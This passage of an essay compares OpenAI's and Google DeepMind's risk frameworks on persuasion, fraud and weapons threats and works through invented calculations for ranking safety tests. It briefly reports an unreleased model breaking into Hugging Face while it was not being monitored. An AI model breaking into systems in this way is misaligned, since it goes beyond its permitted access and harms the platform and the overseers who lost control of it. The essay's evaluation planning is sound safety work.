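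Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as a broader matter for society and regulators. The timing was also unfortunate, because the largest experiments on AI persuasion came out later that year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, instead criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models adapted with extra training). That is a serious gap for misuse, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

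Persuasion partly returned to OpenAI's risk frameworks in May 2026, when the company published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. The framework describes how OpenAI meets new legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

| Threat | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
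| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | Tracked, with two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | Listed as a risk, but without tiers |
| Fraud | No category | No category |
| Cloned voices and fake video | No category | No category |
| Fake sexual images | No category | No category |

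The empty categories mean that no published threshold for fraud would delay a release. OpenAI still addresses these threats through its usage rules and investigators.

OpenAI still appears to leave persuasion outside its tracked risks. On September 1, 2026, it was using the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons for the rewrite, both about hacking: Astra might have reached the framework's critical level, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

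OpenAI argues that monitoring after release defends against many kinds of manipulation better than testing before it. That is reasonable for fraud too, because a company that can see its users' accounts may notice a gang running thousands of similar conversations, which no test before release could reveal. But monitoring covers only the models that a developer hosts, and it doesn't measure how much more money a gang makes by using AI.

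Fraud also fits badly into frameworks designed for catastrophes. OpenAI's systemic risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. All the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 report totaled $893 million, so they would have fallen below that threshold even if a single incident had caused them all. The threshold is sensible for deciding which disasters to prepare for, but it can't be used to rank threats that harm many people through separate, smaller incidents.

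Google DeepMind (2025) has set a capability level for harmful manipulation, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour over many interactions in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This definition fits a long scam conversation better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. Whether Google DeepMind would count fraud depends on how it defines severe harm.

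### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator can test for only one of three threats. One way to estimate the value of each test is to multiply the threat's yearly harm by the share of that harm due to the model and by the chance that the test's result would change a decision. All the inputs below are invented.

| Threat | Yearly harm | Share due to the model | Chance that the test changes a decision | Value of the test |
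| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scam chat | $600 million | 0.1 | 0.2 | $12 million |
| Voice fraud | $100 million | 0.2 | 0.3 | $6 million |
| Political video | $10 million | 0.05 | 0.3 | $0.15 million |

Scam chat ranks first because it does six times as much harm as voice fraud, although the model accounts for a smaller share of that harm. But the order is fragile. The two would rank equally if the model's share of the harm from scam chat were 0.05 instead of 0.1, if voice fraud did $200 million of harm, or if a test of scam chat had only a 0.1 chance of changing a decision.

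The formula also assumes that a changed decision would prevent all the harm the model would have added, but some attackers would switch to another model. If three-quarters of scam gangs could do so without losing anything, the value of testing scam chat would fall to $3 million, half that of voice fraud.

The price of each test matters too. If the scam chat test cost $3 million and the voice test cost $500,000, the chat test would return $4 per dollar spent and the voice test $12. An evaluator with a small budget should then start with the voice test.

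Political video is much further behind. Even if the model were responsible for all of the harm, the test would be worth only $3 million. To match voice fraud with the other inputs unchanged, political video would have to do $400 million of harm a year. A 1% yearly chance that a fake decides a national election, with damage of $40 billion if it does, would produce that figure. No data supports or rules out either number, so people who disagree about political video may really disagree about how bad it would be for a fake to decide an election.

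Fake sexual images don't appear in the table because they often cost victims no money. An evaluator could count victims instead. If there are 10,000 victims a year, the model accounts for 0.8 of the harm, and a test for these images has a 0.3 chance of changing a decision, the test would spare an expected 2,400 people. It would be worth more than the scam chat test to anyone who values sparing one person at more than $5,000, as most people probably would, especially when the victims are children. Evaluators can also avoid putting a price on this harm by ranking threats to people's dignity and safety separately and setting aside part of the budget for them.

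### Events that have not happened

Evaluators can't use incident records to rank a disaster that has never occurred, but they can estimate what a test for it is worth at different probabilities. Assume an attack using AI would do $100 billion of damage, and again that the model accounts for 0.1 of the risk and the test has a 0.3 chance of changing a decision. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, the test is worth $3 million, less than the test for voice fraud. It overtakes the test for scam chat at about 1 in 250, and at 1 in 100 it is worth $30 million and ranks first.

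Experience helps little in choosing between these odds. Ten years without an attack would be 99% likely if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, and 90% likely if it were 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack, and AI models will change many times before then.

OpenAI's experience is a warning against relying on the lack of a precedent. According to Constantin, the company was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires that monitoring when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed.

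The record of terrorism gives some support to lower odds of chemical and biological attacks. Most terrorists use guns and bombs, and chemical and biological weapons account for a tiny share of attacks. A group that wants to kill or frighten people has little reason to spend years on a weapon that may not work. Early evidence also suggested that AI added little. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to information for biological attacks compared with the internet, though the models tested were much weaker than today's.

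The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known exception. It had money, trained scientists and a leader fascinated by unusual weapons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The sarin was impure, and the attackers spread it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas. The cult also tried to make biological weapons but failed, and the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain.

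Even though Aum Shinrikyo was rich and had its own scientists, it found chemical and biological weapons hard to make and use, which helps explain why most terrorists avoid them. But the group had the motive, and a capable model might be able to supply the skills it lacked. If terrorists prefer bombs mainly because other weapons are difficult, that preference could weaken as models improve. Better models may change little if the preference is for bombs' dependability and drama.

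Aum's failures also suggest what to test. The cult knew which weapons it wanted but had trouble producing and spreading them, so a test of whether a model can recite facts about sarin or anthrax would miss the hardest steps. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons comes closer to covering those steps. It applies to models that give meaningful help, including accurate advice when something goes wrong, to someone with only basic training who is trying to create a known threat.

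### A reserve for catastrophes

An evaluator who can't choose between odds of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 could treat them as equally likely and use the average, about 1 in 180. At those odds, the test for the catastrophe is worth $16.5 million, more than the test for scam chat. The higher estimate accounts for most of the average, so this uncertainty is a reason to test for the catastrophe.

This reasoning is easy to abuse. A $100 trillion disaster with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year gets the same score as a $100 billion disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Anyone could move a favourite threat to the top by imagining a bigger disaster, and fraud victims would always come last.

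Evaluators don't have to settle the exact odds of a catastrophe if they spread their tests across several threats. Suppose each further test of the same threat is worth half as much as the previous one, because it finds fewer new problems. The first three tests of scam chat are then worth $12 million, $6 million and $3 million, and the first two of voice fraud are worth $6 million and $3 million. Even if the odds of the catastrophe are 1 in 1,000, the first test for it is worth $3 million, the same as a third test of scam chat. An evaluator with a budget for six tests could therefore cover all three threats without giving up a more valuable test.

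Evaluators also have practical reasons to keep a reserve. A developer that underestimates scam chat can tighten its safeguards after the first wave of complaints, but after a catastrophe it may be too late to do so. Tests for biological weapons also need specialists and secure facilities, which take time to arrange, so a developer that waits for the first attack will not be ready to test its next model.

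The size of the reserve is a matter of judgement, but evaluators can be strict about what goes into most of it. A proposed catastrophe should have a named attacker, a plausible series of steps and at least one difficult step where a model might help. These requirements would exclude most disasters whose only support is a large invented number. They would also exclude dangers that nobody has thought of yet, a gap that Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in their framework. Some of the reserve should therefore go to open-ended testing, in which experts look for dangerous abilities without a particular attack in mind.
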